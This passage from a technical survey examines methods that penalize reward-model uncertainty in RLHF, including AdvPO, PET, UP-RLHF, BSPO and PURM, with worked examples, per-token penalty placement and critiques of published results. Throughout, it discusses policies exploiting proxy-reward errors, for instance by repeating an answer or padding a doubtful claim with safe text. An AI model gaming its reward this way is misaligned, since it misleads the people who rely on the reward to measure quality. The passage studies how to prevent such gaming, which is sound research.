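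3. Subtract the average embedding of the reference responses to those prompts. The result is g.
4. Compute v = M⁻¹g/λ\* once for the batch.
5. Subtract eᵀv from the reward of each response, rescale the result, and continue with the usual KL penalty and PPO update.

The method adds little computation or memory. The reward model already computes the embedding, the product M⁻¹g takes about d² multiplications per batch, and each response then needs only d more. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, d is 4,096, so M⁻¹ takes up about 67 megabytes in single precision. An ensemble of three such models would need two more full networks in memory, and every response would have to pass through all three. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on eight A100 GPUs, which took about one day for reward modeling and two for PPO.

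Averaging over a small batch makes g look larger than it is, because random differences between the responses do not cancel completely. In the extreme case of a single response and no reference, g is that response's own embedding e, and the deduction becomes b·√(eᵀM⁻¹e), the ordinary per-response penalty. These experiments used batches of 64 responses, and a moving average of g over several batches would reduce the noise further.

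### An example with two responses

Suppose an embedding has two coordinates. The first records whether a response answers the question, and the second is 1 for a long response and −1 for a short one. The trained weights are φ̂ = (1, 1), so the reward model gives higher scores both for answering the question and for length. Let M be the diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 4, and let b = 4. Considered separately, the weight on answering can be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.4. The weight on length can be anywhere from −1 to 3, so the data don't determine whether length is good or bad.

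The policy can give a long answer, with embedding (1, 1) and estimated reward 2, or a short answer, with embedding (1, −1) and estimated reward 0. There is no reference response and no KL penalty. Both answers have the same uncertainty, 4·√(1/100 + 1/4) ≈ 2.04, so a per-response penalty lowers both rewards equally and the policy always gives the long answer.

| Policy | Estimated reward | Adversary's weights | Worst-case reward | Average of per-response bounds |
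|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always long | 2.00 | (0.92, −0.96) | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Always short | 0.00 | (0.92, 2.96) | −2.04 | −2.04 |
| Half and half | 1.00 | (0.60, 1.00) | 0.60 | −1.04 |
| 56% long, 44% short | 1.12 | (0.65, 0.00) | 0.65 | −0.92 |

The adversarial objective is highest for a policy that mixes long and short answers. If the policy always gives the long answer, the adversary chooses weights that penalize length. The long answer is then worth −0.04 and the short one 1.88, so PPO raises the probability of the short answer. At an even split, changing the weight on length doesn't lower the expected reward, because the effects on the long and short answers cancel. The adversary lowers the weight on answering instead. This makes the long answer worth 1.60 and the short one −0.40, so PPO raises the probability of the long answer. With small enough steps, the policy settles at about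 56% long, where the adversary's weights make both answers worth 0.65.

The exact solution maximizes 1 + t − 4·√(0.01 + t²/4), where t is the share of long answers minus the share of short ones. The maximum is at t ≈ 0.115. If b is below about 2.04, the maximum is at t = 1, and AdvPO also gives only the long answer.

### The claim of being less pessimistic

Zhang and colleagues prove that AdvPO uses uncertainty "less conservatively" than a per-response penalty does. They conclude that it is better at improving the policy. The proof rests on the triangle inequality. The length of an average vector is never more than the average length of the vectors, so

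√(gᵀM⁻¹g) ≤ E_π[√(eᵀM⁻¹e)]

when there is no reference, and the same holds with a reference if e stands for each response's difference from it. At equal b, AdvPO's lower bound on the policy's reward is therefore never below the average of the per-response bounds. The last two columns of the table show the gap, which is largest for policies that mix the two answers.

However, this doesn't establish which method produces the better policy, because a developer tunes the weight of each penalty separately, and a per-response penalty with a smaller weight is also less pessimistic. In the example, AdvPO has the higher lower bound but, contrary to the usual reading of the lemma, gives up 0.88 points of estimated reward for safety, while the per-response penalty gives up none. No weight would lead the per-response penalty to the mix, because the two uncertainties are equal. The practical difference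 is that only AdvPO accounts for whether the errors of different responses would offset one another.

Offsetting protects only the average reward. Suppose length is harmful, with true weights (1, −1), which lie on the edge of the region. The mixed policy then has an average true reward of 0.88, but 56% of its users receive an answer worth 0 while the others receive one worth 2. The vector g also averages over prompts, so long answers to some questions can offset short answers to others. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm a few terrible responses would do in the application. Even the protection of the average depends on the reward being linear in the embedding. If very long and very short answers are both bad, their errors add up instead of cancelling, and the adversary cannot represent this because it can only change the weights of a linear function.

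### Reference responses

Without a reference, the adversary in the example can always reduce the weight on answering, which lowers an evenly split policy's score by 0.40 points. Both responses answer the question, so no choice between them avoids this reduction. Subtracting the embedding of a reference response that also answers the question sets the first coordinate of g to zero, which removes the reduction. Zhang and colleagues add references for this reason, since AdvPO would otherwise become too pessimistic. The deduction is then zero for a policy whose average embedding matches that of the references, and it grows with the distance between them.

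The references also pull the policy towards themselves. With b = 4 and the short answer as the reference, each unit of length towards the long answer adds 1 point of estimated reward but 2 points of deduction, so the best policy copies the short answer. If the long answer is the reference, the best policy copies that one. The policy chooses the long answer regardless of the reference only when b is below 2. A reference response therefore acts as a default as well as a correction, much as it did for a lower bound on reward differences.

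Zhang and colleagues require the references to have a positive true reward on average. This condition is hard to check directly, because comparisons do not determine where zero lies on the reward scale. A developer can more easily ask whether they would be content with a policy that reproduced the references. Zhang and colleagues used the preferred response to each prompt as the reference in their experiments with a gold reward.

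With a fixed reward model, subtracting the reference reward lowers the reward of every response to a prompt by the same amount. The best policy therefore stays the same, although PPO may still learn faster or more steadily.

### Comparisons inform only differences

The matrix M can understate uncertainty about the reward weights, and references only partly fix this. A Bradley-Terry label depends on φᵀ(e₁ − e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are the embeddings of the two responses in a pair, so it carries no information about the weight of any feature that both responses share. But M adds up the embeddings of individual responses, so a shared feature makes M large and its weight appears well known.

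Zhu, Jiao and Jordan avoided this in 2023 with pessimistic maximum likelihood. They assume a reward that is linear in fixed features, fit its weights to comparisons, and choose the policy with the highest worst-case reward over a confidence region, as AdvPO later did. But they build the region from the feature differences within pairs, and they subtract a reference vector from the policy's average features. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* lists this among several methods that have strong guarantees but that developers can rarely apply, arguing that elliptical uncertainty estimates offer little guidance for modern language models. AdvPO was meant to make the approach practical, but it also changed the matrix that defines the region. Zhang and colleagues derive their region by adapting a proof for problems in which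 each observation depends on a single feature vector, whereas each preference label depends on two.

An identity shows how much the change matters:

e₁e₁ᵀ + e₂e₂ᵀ = ½(e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₂)ᵀ + ½(e₁ + e₂)(e₁ + e₂)ᵀ.

Apart from εI, M is half a matrix of differences, which reflects what can be learned from the labels, plus half a matrix of sums, which does not. At a given b, using M can overstate the uncertainty in a direction by a factor of at most √2, but it can understate it by an arbitrarily large factor.

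The diagonal matrix in the example could have come from fifty pairs in which one response has the embedding (1, 0.2) and the other (1, −0.2). Each difference is (0, 0.4), up to sign, so the squared differences sum to 0 in the first coordinate and 8 in the second. The labels therefore contain no information about the weight on answering, which M bounds between 0.6 and 1.4. Suppose the policy finds a response with a first coordinate of 3, perhaps by repeating its answer three times. Compared with a reference that has the same length coordinate and a first coordinate of 1, the estimated gain is 2 and AdvPO deducts only 0.8. It treats the remaining 1.2 as safe, although no annotator compared two responses that differed in this coordinate.

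Replacing M with the matrix of differences, plus εI, would fix this without extra computation. The Bayesian head in *RewardUQ* already uses such a matrix. References would then be essential, because without them uncertainty about shared features would dominate the deduction for every policy.

Zhang and colleagues have evidence that the estimate based on M tracks errors in practice. During PPO runs with a gold reward model, they measured the correlation between the estimated uncertainty and the gap between proxy and gold rewards. It was 0.98 on a dialogue dataset and 0.99 on a summarization dataset, compared with 0.79 and −0.59 for an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models. But the gap and the uncertainty both rise as PPO continues, so anything else that grew during training would also correlate with the gap. The experiment does not compare M with a matrix of differences.

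### Results on dialogue and summarization

The two datasets are Anthropic HH, which contains about 170,000 conversations with an assistant and human preferences for more helpful and harmless replies, and TL;DR, which contains summaries of Reddit posts. In the gold-reward experiment, a 13-billion-parameter model labeled the comparisons, and both the policy and the proxy used Llama-7B. Zhang and colleagues set β to zero to maximize overoptimization. Plain PPO overoptimized on both datasets. Under AdvPO, the gold reward stayed high, the KL divergence stayed small and the average uncertainty of the responses remained stable. This shows that AdvPO can limit overoptimization even when β is zero.

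In a second experiment, they trained the reward model on the human preferences and compared the resulting policies in pairs, on 200 prompts from Anthropic HH and 100 from TL;DR. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, once in each order. If the verdicts disagreed or GPT-4 declared a tie, three people voted. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which AdvPO won, tied and lost, followed by wins minus losses.

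| Opponent of AdvPO | HH: win / tie / loss | HH margin | TL;DR: win / tie / loss | TL;DR margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 11.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 | 57 |
| PPO with references | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 10.5 | 55 / 6 / 39 | 16 |
| AdvPO without references | 36.5 / 33.0 / 30.5 | 6.0 | 74 / 9 / 17 | 57 |
| Per-response penalty, same uncertainty estimate | 36.0 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 11.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 | 37 |
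| Per-response penalty, three 3B models | 43.0 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 12.5 | 77 / 3 / 20 | 57 |
| Same, with references | 38.0 / 40.5 / 21.5 | 16.5 | 76 / 5 / 19 | 57 |
| Per-response penalty, three 7B models | 29.3 / 48.8 / 21.9 | 7.4 | 60 / 7 / 33 | 27 |
| Per-response penalty, five low-rank adapters | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19.0 | 46.5 | 84 / 0 / 16 | 68 |

AdvPO wins every comparison. On TL;DR most of the margins are far too large to be chance. On Anthropic HH they are modest, and some are weak evidence. The result against AdvPO without references is 73 wins to 61, and two equally good policies would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. (The HH percentages for the ensemble of 7B models cannot come from 200 prompts, so that comparison probably used a different number. Zhang and colleagues print the HH margin over PPO with references as 10.0, but their win and loss figures give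 10.5.)

The adversary's own contribution is harder to isolate. On TL;DR, AdvPO beats plain PPO and AdvPO without references by the same 57 points, which suggests that the adversary added little there without references. AdvPO beats PPO with references by only 16 points (55 wins to 39), and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. References alone therefore seem to account for much of the gain, even though subtracting their rewards from a fixed reward function doesn't change PPO's best policy. They must help PPO by changing how training proceeds, for example by making rewards easier to compare across prompts. These inferences are tentative because win rates are not always transitive.

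The table also contains a per-response penalty that uses AdvPO's own uncertainty estimate. That policy beat plain PPO by 6.5 points on HH and 20 on TL;DR, and lost to AdvPO by 11.5 and 37. But it used no references, so it differs from AdvPO in both the form of the penalty and the use of references. On TL;DR it lost to full AdvPO by a smaller margin than AdvPO without references did, which hints that the per-response form may even have been better without references. The only per-response penalty with references uses the ensemble of 3B models, whose uncertainty correlated negatively with the actual errors on TL;DR. The table therefore lacks a fair test of the adversary, which would give both forms the same uncertainty estimate and the same references.

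Checkpoint selection also favored AdvPO. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts, which is a poor choice if the policy is already overoptimizing. For AdvPO, they required a high reward without a continuing rise in uncertainty. They set β to 0.05 in these runs and don't report searching for a better value.

### Making the reward model itself pessimistic

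AdvPO recomputes the adversary's weights throughout policy training. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, run the adversary beforehand and then keep the resulting reward model fixed. Their method, PET, fine-tunes the entire network to minimize

average reward of the best-of-n responses − average reward of reference responses + c · (loss on the comparisons).

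In each round, the base policy writes 64 responses to a prompt and the current reward model picks the one it scores highest. An update then lowers the score of that response relative to a reference response, while a loss on the preference data keeps the model consistent with the comparisons. The weight c replaces the radius b, because the adversary may choose any reward function but incurs a penalty for a poor fit. With best-of-n sampling, PET needs no inner loop of policy training, because among all policies that pick one of n samples by some reward function, the one that picks by r has the highest average r.

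Xu and colleagues tested PET with 1-billion-parameter Pythia models on TL;DR. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model judged how often the selected summary beat one written by a person. (The caption of their table names a movie-review dataset, but their introduction gives the same figures for summarization.)

| Reward model used for best-of-n | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
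| Fine-tuned with PET | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |
| Ordinary | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |

PET does better at every n, but its lead shrinks from 9.8 points to 2.6. The ordinary reward model's win rate never falls in this range, so there is no sign of overoptimization. The table therefore shows that PET improves selection, but not whether it helps under harder optimization, which PPO tests. Without a KL penalty, PPO reached a win rate of 7.2% when trained on the ordinary reward and 40.8% when trained on the PET reward, at a KL divergence of 114. Ordinary PPO with a KL penalty reached 40.2% at a divergence of 9.2. PET thus prevented the collapse, but its win rate was only 0.6 points higher than the standard method's.

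Theory gives limited support for using PPO this way. Xu and colleagues prove that the best-of-n policy for the PET reward comes close to any other best-of-n policy that the data cover, if the reward model can represent the true reward. Best of 64 stays within about 3.2 nats of the base policy, so a policy at a divergence of 114 lies far outside that family. Fixing the reward first also removes the reason to mix answers. In the example with long and short answers, the most pessimistic fixed weights are (0.65, 0), under which both answers score 0.65. A greedy optimizer may then always choose the long answer, which brings the worst case back to −0.04.

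### Pessimism in direct preference training

The policy in direct preference optimization (DPO) implies a reward for each response, namely β·log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In 2024, Zhihan Liu and colleagues used this to turn an adversary into an ordinary training loss. As Xu and colleagues describe it, their starting point is nearly the same as PET's but keeps the KL penalty, which makes a short derivation possible. For a given reward r, the highest attainable value of average reward minus KL penalty is the average of β·log Z(x), where Z(x) is the constant that makes the optimal policy's probabilities sum to one. The reward of a reference response under r is β·log(π(y_ref | x)/π_ref(y_ref | x)) + β·log Z(x). Subtracting the second from the first leaves

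−β · E[log(π(y_ref | x)/π_ref(y_ref | x))].

An adversary that minimizes this quantity raises the probability of the reference responses, which is exactly what supervised fine-tuning on those responses does. The method therefore amounts to the DPO loss plus a supervised loss. Like AdvPO, it addresses the policy as a whole, and it needs no uncertainty estimate. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, it did worse than plain DPO, with a win rate of 34.0% against 38.8% on summarization.

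Houliston, Pace and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization*, apply a per-response penalty instead. Subtracting an uncertainty u from each reward adds the margin u(preferred) − u(rejected) inside the DPO loss. An uncertain preferred response then receives a weaker push upwards, and an uncertain rejected response a stronger push downwards. If both are equally uncertain, the margin is zero and the penalty has no effect. To prevent this, they multiply each reward by e^(−u/τ), where τ controls the strength. With GPT-2 Medium on Anthropic HH, this version did better overall than plain DPO. However, like Singha's discount, it raises negative rewards, and implied rewards are often negative. Also, at the start of training, when all implied rewards are zero, the first update for an uncertain preferred response is larger by a factor of e^(u/τ). The penalty makes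 training more cautious only later, because training then fits the same label with a smaller implied reward.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* describes PEPO, an ensemble method that trains several DPO policies on separate parts of the data, each as a low-rank adapter on a shared model. After the correction for free constants, PEPO gives each response the lowest probability that any member assigns and rescales the results to sum to one. To sample from this distribution, it draws a response from one member and accepts it less often when the other members assign it lower probability. The larger experiments use a faster approximation that combines the members one token at a time. The table gives win rates against the initial model on AlpacaEval2, a benchmark of instruction-following prompts, with each method at its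 best epoch.

| Starting model | PEPO | DPO with a chi-squared penalty | DPO plus supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The responses in the training data came from many different language models, which puts the other two methods at a disadvantage because their guarantees require knowing the distribution that produced the data. PEPO's guarantee does not, but it covers only a finite table of prompts and responses, with no generalization between them. Plain DPO improved for a few epochs and then declined sharply, while PEPO's performance stayed level with two ensemble members for the 7B models and three for Llama. Adding more members for the 7B models worsened the results because each member then learned from less data. PEPO is related to the per-response rules because it takes the minimum separately for each response.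 It also produces a sampling procedure instead of a single trained network, and exact sampling takes longest on prompts where the members disagree.

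## Adding the penalty to reinforcement learning: whole responses or single tokens

A reward model scores a finished response, but PPO adjusts the probability of one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A developer therefore has to decide which tokens receive which part of the reward. The same uncertainty estimate and penalty weight can produce different policies, depending on which tokens receive the penalty and how the code then processes the reward.

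### Where each term enters a PPO update

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) describes the token-level view that PPO uses. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and each action receives a reward. For most tokens that reward is only the KL penalty, −β times the log ratio of the policy's probability for the token to the reference model's. The last token also receives the reward model's score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this as the usual setup. To add a per-response uncertainty penalty, the code only has to replace the score μ with μ − kσ, which puts the uncertainty penalty on the last token too.

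Suppose response B from the earlier example, with a mean of 2.9 and a standard deviation of 1.20 across the ensemble, were only four tokens long. With β = 0.1 and k = 1, the rewards could look like this:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio to the reference model | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| KL charge | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.10 |
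| Reward score | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Penalty on the last token | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.20 | −1.20 |
| Reward still to come | 1.60 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 1.64 | |
| Penalty spread evenly instead | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −1.20 |
| Reward still to come | 1.60 | 1.95 | 2.27 | 2.54 | |

PPO weights each token's update by its advantage, which is the reward from that token onward minus what a value network predicted from the text before it. With the penalty on the last token, all four tokens have nearly the same reward to come, so the update barely distinguishes between them. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) identifies this as a source of instability in ordinary RLHF. Every token's advantage depends on the same score, the advantages tend to share a sign, and the problem is worse when the value network predicts poorly.

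Most implementations also reduce the effect of the value network's later prediction errors on earlier tokens, commonly by a factor of 0.95 per token. An unpredicted penalty at the end of a response then counts for about 8% of its size 50 tokens earlier, and for almost nothing 200 tokens earlier. The penalty therefore affects the training of early tokens mainly through the value network, which must first learn to predict uncertainty from unfinished text.

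### Spreading the penalty over tokens

Without discounting, moving the penalty to other tokens does not change the objective as long as the total penalty stays the same. Every response keeps its total reward, so the best policy is the same. Only the credit assigned to each token and the variance of the updates can differ.

PPO may still fail to reach that policy. When it updates a token's probability, it counts only the rewards from that token onward, which assumes that later tokens can't change earlier rewards. An even split breaks this assumption because token 1's share of the penalty depends on what the policy writes later. Suppose a 100-token response has a penalty of 1, caused entirely by an invented citation at token 90. If the whole penalty is placed on the last token, PPO counts all of it against token 90. If the penalty is split evenly, PPO counts only the shares of tokens 90 to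 100, or 0.11. An even split therefore weakens the penalty most for the last tokens, whichever tokens caused it.

A better split penalizes each token for the change it makes in the estimated uncertainty. Let σ_t be the estimated uncertainty of the text after t tokens, and let the penalty on token t be k(σ_t − σ_{t−1}). These penalties add up to k(σ_T − σ₀), where σ₀ depends only on the prompt and so cannot affect which response is best. Each penalty depends only on text already written, and token 90 now receives the whole penalty for the uncertainty it adds, as soon as it adds it. The reward model can compute every σ_t in one pass over the response, but its scoring head was trained only on finished responses, so its estimates for half a sentence may be erratic. Those errors cancel in the total, so they make the updates noisier without changing the objective.

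The two methods are no longer equivalent when rewards are discounted. With a discount factor of 0.99 per token, a penalty of 1 on the last of 200 tokens has a discounted value of about 0.14 at the start of the response, while the same penalty spread evenly across the tokens has a value of 0.43. Because the reward score remains on the last token, spreading the penalty makes it about three times larger relative to the score.

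Estimating uncertainty separately for each token and adding the results gives a different penalty, one that grows with length. At 0.02 per token, the penalty is 1 for 50 tokens and 4 for 200, which favors short answers regardless of quality. The KL penalty also adds up over tokens, but that sum is justified because the log ratio of a response is exactly the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. Standard deviations add only if the errors are perfectly correlated. If the errors were independent, their variances would add, and the standard deviation of the total would be 0.14 for 50 tokens and 0.28 for 200.

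Averaging the penalty over tokens stops it from growing with length but encourages longer responses. A single token with an uncertainty of 2 adds 0.04 to the penalty in a response of 50 tokens and 0.01 in one of 200, so the policy can dilute a doubtful claim with safe text. Averaging only the loss leaves the growth in place. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026), which works with a reward for every token, divides each response's PPO loss by its number of tokens. With a penalty of 0.02 per token, the future penalty at the average token is still 0.51 in the 50-token response and 2.01 in the 200-token one.

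### Work on token-level and step-level uncertainty

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing where the penalty should be applied. Its method, BSPO, keeps the word-prediction head on the reward model and trains it on the responses in the preference data. For each token the policy writes, this head estimates how probable the token would have been in that data. If the estimate is zero, BSPO sets the value of choosing that token to the lowest total reward possible. All other tokens keep their ordinary value. The penalty therefore acts through the value network, starting at the first token with zero estimated probability.

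A network's output probabilities are never exactly zero, so a practical version needs a threshold. The floor is r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the lowest reward and γ is the discount factor. This is infinite at γ = 1, the usual setting for language models, so an undiscounted version needs a different floor.

To test whether unsupported tokens indicate unreliable rewards, Dai and colleagues collected responses written during training and paired each with a response from the initial model. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91% of the pairs with fully supported responses and 58.10% of those with unsupported ones. But unsupported responses became more common as training went on, so part of this gap may exist because the policy had more time to exploit the proxy's errors.

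The main experiment used a gold model based on Llama3-8B, proxies of 774 million, 1.1 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, and Alpaca-7B as the policy. BSPO reached the highest gold reward with all three proxies. Most of the other methods overoptimized, including two that penalized the whole-response reward using an ensemble of four reward models, one through the ensemble's variance and the other by taking its minimum. Dai and colleagues suggest that acting on individual tokens may explain BSPO's advantage. But BSPO also uses a different signal, because it measures whether the text resembles the training data, while the ensemble methods measure how much reward models disagree about it. Applying the ensemble penalties to individual tokens, or subtracting a whole-response penalty for unsupported tokens, would have separated the two explanations.

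Step-level work is mostly about process reward models, which score each step of a solution, for example in mathematics. Researchers have so far used the uncertainty of these scores for other purposes than penalizing a policy in training:

| Work | What is uncertain | Use |
|---|---|---|
| *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) | The score of a reasoning step | Choosing which examples to label |
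| *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) | A language model's verdict on a step | Judging how far to trust the verdict; use against reward hacking left for future work |
| *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) | The score of a step, and the policy's own behavior | Better step scores and better selection among sampled solutions |
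| *PS-PPO* (2026) | Whether an unfinished response will succeed | Choosing where to cut responses during training |
| *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) | The policy's choice of next token | Weighting the updates of individual tokens |

The last two do not measure reward uncertainty. In *PS-PPO*, a response succeeds or fails, and the variance of the outcome after t tokens is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success from that point. This variance is largest at p = 0.5, even if the reward is perfectly accurate. The entropy of the next token is high wherever many continuations are plausible, even if all of them are good. Subtracting either quantity from the reward would discourage the policy from attempting hard problems or varying its wording, without specifically targeting overrated responses.

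As of October 2026, no published study appears to compare a last-token penalty with a token-level one while holding the uncertainty estimate and its total fixed. Applying the penalty at the last token is the sensible default because it needs no estimate for unfinished text and creates no incentive to make responses shorter or longer.

### UP-RLHF: a centred penalty and a separate KL loss

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, keep the penalty on the whole response but change how it combines with the other terms. Their method, UP-RLHF, gives PPO the reward

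μ − k(σ − σ̄),

where σ̄ is the average uncertainty of all responses seen so far in training. It leaves the KL charge out of this reward and adds it as a separate loss,

c · E[(log π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))²].

Subtracting σ̄ does not change which response is best, because at any moment it adds the same amount to every reward. It keeps the average penalty near zero, so the value network does not start with a large error to correct. Because σ̄ averages over the whole run, it lags behind changes in uncertainty. If uncertainty is 0.5 for the first half of training and 1.0 for the second, σ̄ ends at 0.75, and the average response then loses 0.25k of reward.

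Zhai and colleagues separate the KL term to stop the three quantities from interfering with each other. They also point out that the usual KL penalty can increase the reward for a particular response. For example, the policy gives token 3 in the table above a lower probability than the reference model does, so its log ratio is negative and PPO adds 0.03 to its reward. If the policy samples a poor response of this kind and the reward model overrates it, the KL term reinforces the mistake. The squared version is never negative, so it can't add to the reward.

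On fresh samples, the squared loss has the same average gradient as an ordinary KL penalty with β = 2c. Differentiating the loss while holding the sampled responses fixed gives 2c · log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π for each response, and the gradient of the KL divergence is the average of log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π over the policy's responses. For a developer moving from β = 0.1 to this loss, the equivalent starting point is therefore c = 0.05. In practice, the switch means that the KL term no longer passes through the value network or PPO's clipping, and that rescaling the reward no longer rescales the KL penalty.

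UP-RLHF estimates uncertainty using five low-rank adapters on one reward model, with a training term that pushes their weights apart. Without that term, uncertainty rose quickly until the KL divergence reached about 50, and then did little to distinguish good responses from those of overoptimized policies, which had KL divergences of roughly 50 to 100. With the term, uncertainty rose gradually over the whole range.

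For summarization, Zhai and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter OPT policy on TL;DR, with a 350-million-parameter reward model and a 6-billion-parameter gold model. The clearest evidence is an ablation with four random seeds, in which both versions used the same ensemble. Optimizing the ensemble's mean alone led to marked overoptimization. Adding the penalty removed the overoptimization and raised the gold reward, but lowered the final proxy reward. A working penalty should lower the proxy reward, so a developer cannot use that reward to compare the two runs.

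UP-RLHF also reached a higher gold reward on summarization than ordinary RLHF, at a smaller KL divergence. The two methods differed in both the penalty and the reward model, because ordinary RLHF used a single fully fine-tuned reward model. In the second task, dialogue with Llama2-7B, the ensemble's mean ranked 72.0% of preference pairs correctly even without the penalty, against 68.5% for the single model. The gold model for dialogue had 3 billion parameters, fewer than the reward model it was used to check, and Zhai and colleagues chose it because it was trained on more data. They acknowledge that the penalty may be too conservative about good responses close to the training data.

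Zhang and colleagues later built two versions of this adapter ensemble and reported results from the better one for each dataset. The ensemble was the weakest of the methods they compared with AdvPO.

### The Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model: uncertainty from recent rewards

UP-RLHF uses the history of a run only to centre its penalty, whereas *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses it to define uncertainty. Its reward model, PURM, outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response and treats the reward as normally distributed. Training maximizes the probability of the observed preferences, averaged over the possible rewards of both responses. A correct prediction lowers both standard deviations, and a wrong one raises them.

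PURM does not use σ directly as the penalty. It measures how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient:

overlap = √(2σ₁σ₂/(σ₁² + σ₂²)) · exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(4(σ₁² + σ₂²))).

The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 for distant ones. During PPO, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Score each new response and store its μ and σ.
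2. Apply no penalty until the store holds more than 100 responses.
3. After that, compute u, the average overlap between the new response and the most recent million in the store.
4. Give PPO the reward μ − 10u.

The window can hold all the responses from a 960-step run at up to about a thousand responses per step, so responses from the start of training still affect the penalty at the end.

Sun and colleagues argue that a large σ matters little if the reward is far from all others, since the response is then clearly better or clearly worse. But a reward far above all others is also what an overrated response looks like. Suppose every stored response has mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

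| New response | Overlap u | Penalized reward |
|---|---|---|
| μ = 0, σ = 1 | 1.00 | −10.0 |
| μ = 0, σ = 3 | 0.77 | −7.7 |
| μ = 4, σ = 1 | 0.14 | 2.6 |
| μ = 4, σ = 3 | 0.52 | −1.2 |

The penalty correctly favors the more certain of the two responses with a high mean, but it favors the less certain of the two average ones. It also increases the gap between a high score and an average one, from 4 points to 12.6 when both have σ = 1. PURM's penalized reward is therefore not a lower bound on the true reward, and its weight of 10 is not comparable with k or λ, because an overlap has no units. The overlap also compares rewards across prompts, although preference comparisons don't determine each prompt's zero point.

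In the RLHF test, the reward model used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the policy was Qwen2.5-3B. For prompts from Anthropic HH, GPT-4o-mini compared the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. The policy's win rate before training was 14.6%.

| Reward used in PPO | Highest win rate | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Mean of five models | 47.0% | 896 |
| Minimum of five models | 50.3% | 896 |
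| Mean of five minus 0.5 × variance | 47.8% | 896 |
| Bayesian ensemble of heads (BRME) | 40.7% | 832 |
| Model trained on augmented data (RRM) | 49.2% | 576 |
| PURM | 54.7% | 960 |

PURM reached the highest win rate, 5.6 points above the ordinary reward model. With the penalty weight set to 0, PURM performed about as well as the ordinary model, which suggests that the gain comes from the penalty. At a weight of 50, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. The evidence for longer useful training is weaker, because all the steps in the table are multiples of 64 and the peaks at steps 896 and 960 may be only one evaluation apart. The variance penalty improved on the plain ensemble mean by less than a point. Its weight came from earlier work, whereas Sun and colleagues tried several weights for PURM.

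They also found that the overlap worked better than subtracting σ. The overlap lies between 0 and 1, while σ is measured in reward points, so this comparison is fair only if the penalty weight was tuned separately for each. In separate tests, PURM's uncertainty rose as they reversed more of the training labels, up to half, and was higher on legal, mathematical and foreign-language text than on ordinary chat. It therefore reflects both inconsistent labels and lack of data, although a penalty should respond only to lack of data.

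### Rescaling the reward

Many PPO implementations divide rewards by a running standard deviation to keep updates at a steady size. Zhang and colleagues found that this clearly hindered learning in their experiments. The running standard deviation kept rising during training, which shrank the rewards. Removing the division improved the results.

If the code divides the reward by its standard deviation but leaves out the KL term, the KL constraint also becomes stronger as the standard deviation grows. Dividing the reward by 4 has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by 4, so if β = 0.05 and the standard deviation rises from 1 to 4, the run ends with the equivalent of β = 0.2. The uncertainty penalty might then appear to be preventing overoptimization when the policy is under a much stronger KL constraint.

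Zhang and colleagues also noticed that subtracting a penalty makes the rewards smaller, which resembles lowering the learning rate. To compensate, they multiply the penalized reward by a ratio of the running means before and after the subtraction. The original mean has to be the numerator to restore the original scale. If it is 2 and the penalized mean is 1, the factor is 2. This is risky because the reward's zero point is arbitrary, so the penalized mean can be close to zero or negative. With a penalized mean of 0.1 the factor becomes 20, and with −0.1 it becomes −20, which would train the policy towards the worst responses. A ratio of standard deviations avoids both problems.

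The code should compute μ − kσ before applying any scaling, because scaling only the mean changes the effective k.

### Normalizing within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no value network. It samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Every token of a response gets the result as its advantage, so it makes no difference whether the penalty is placed on the last token or split evenly across tokens. GRPO also adds KL as a separate loss term, as UP-RLHF does.

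If the three example responses form a group, one standard deviation of penalty changes the advantages as follows:

| | A | B | C | Standard deviation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward μ | 2.00 | 2.90 | 2.50 | 0.37 |
| Advantage | −1.27 | 1.18 | 0.09 | |
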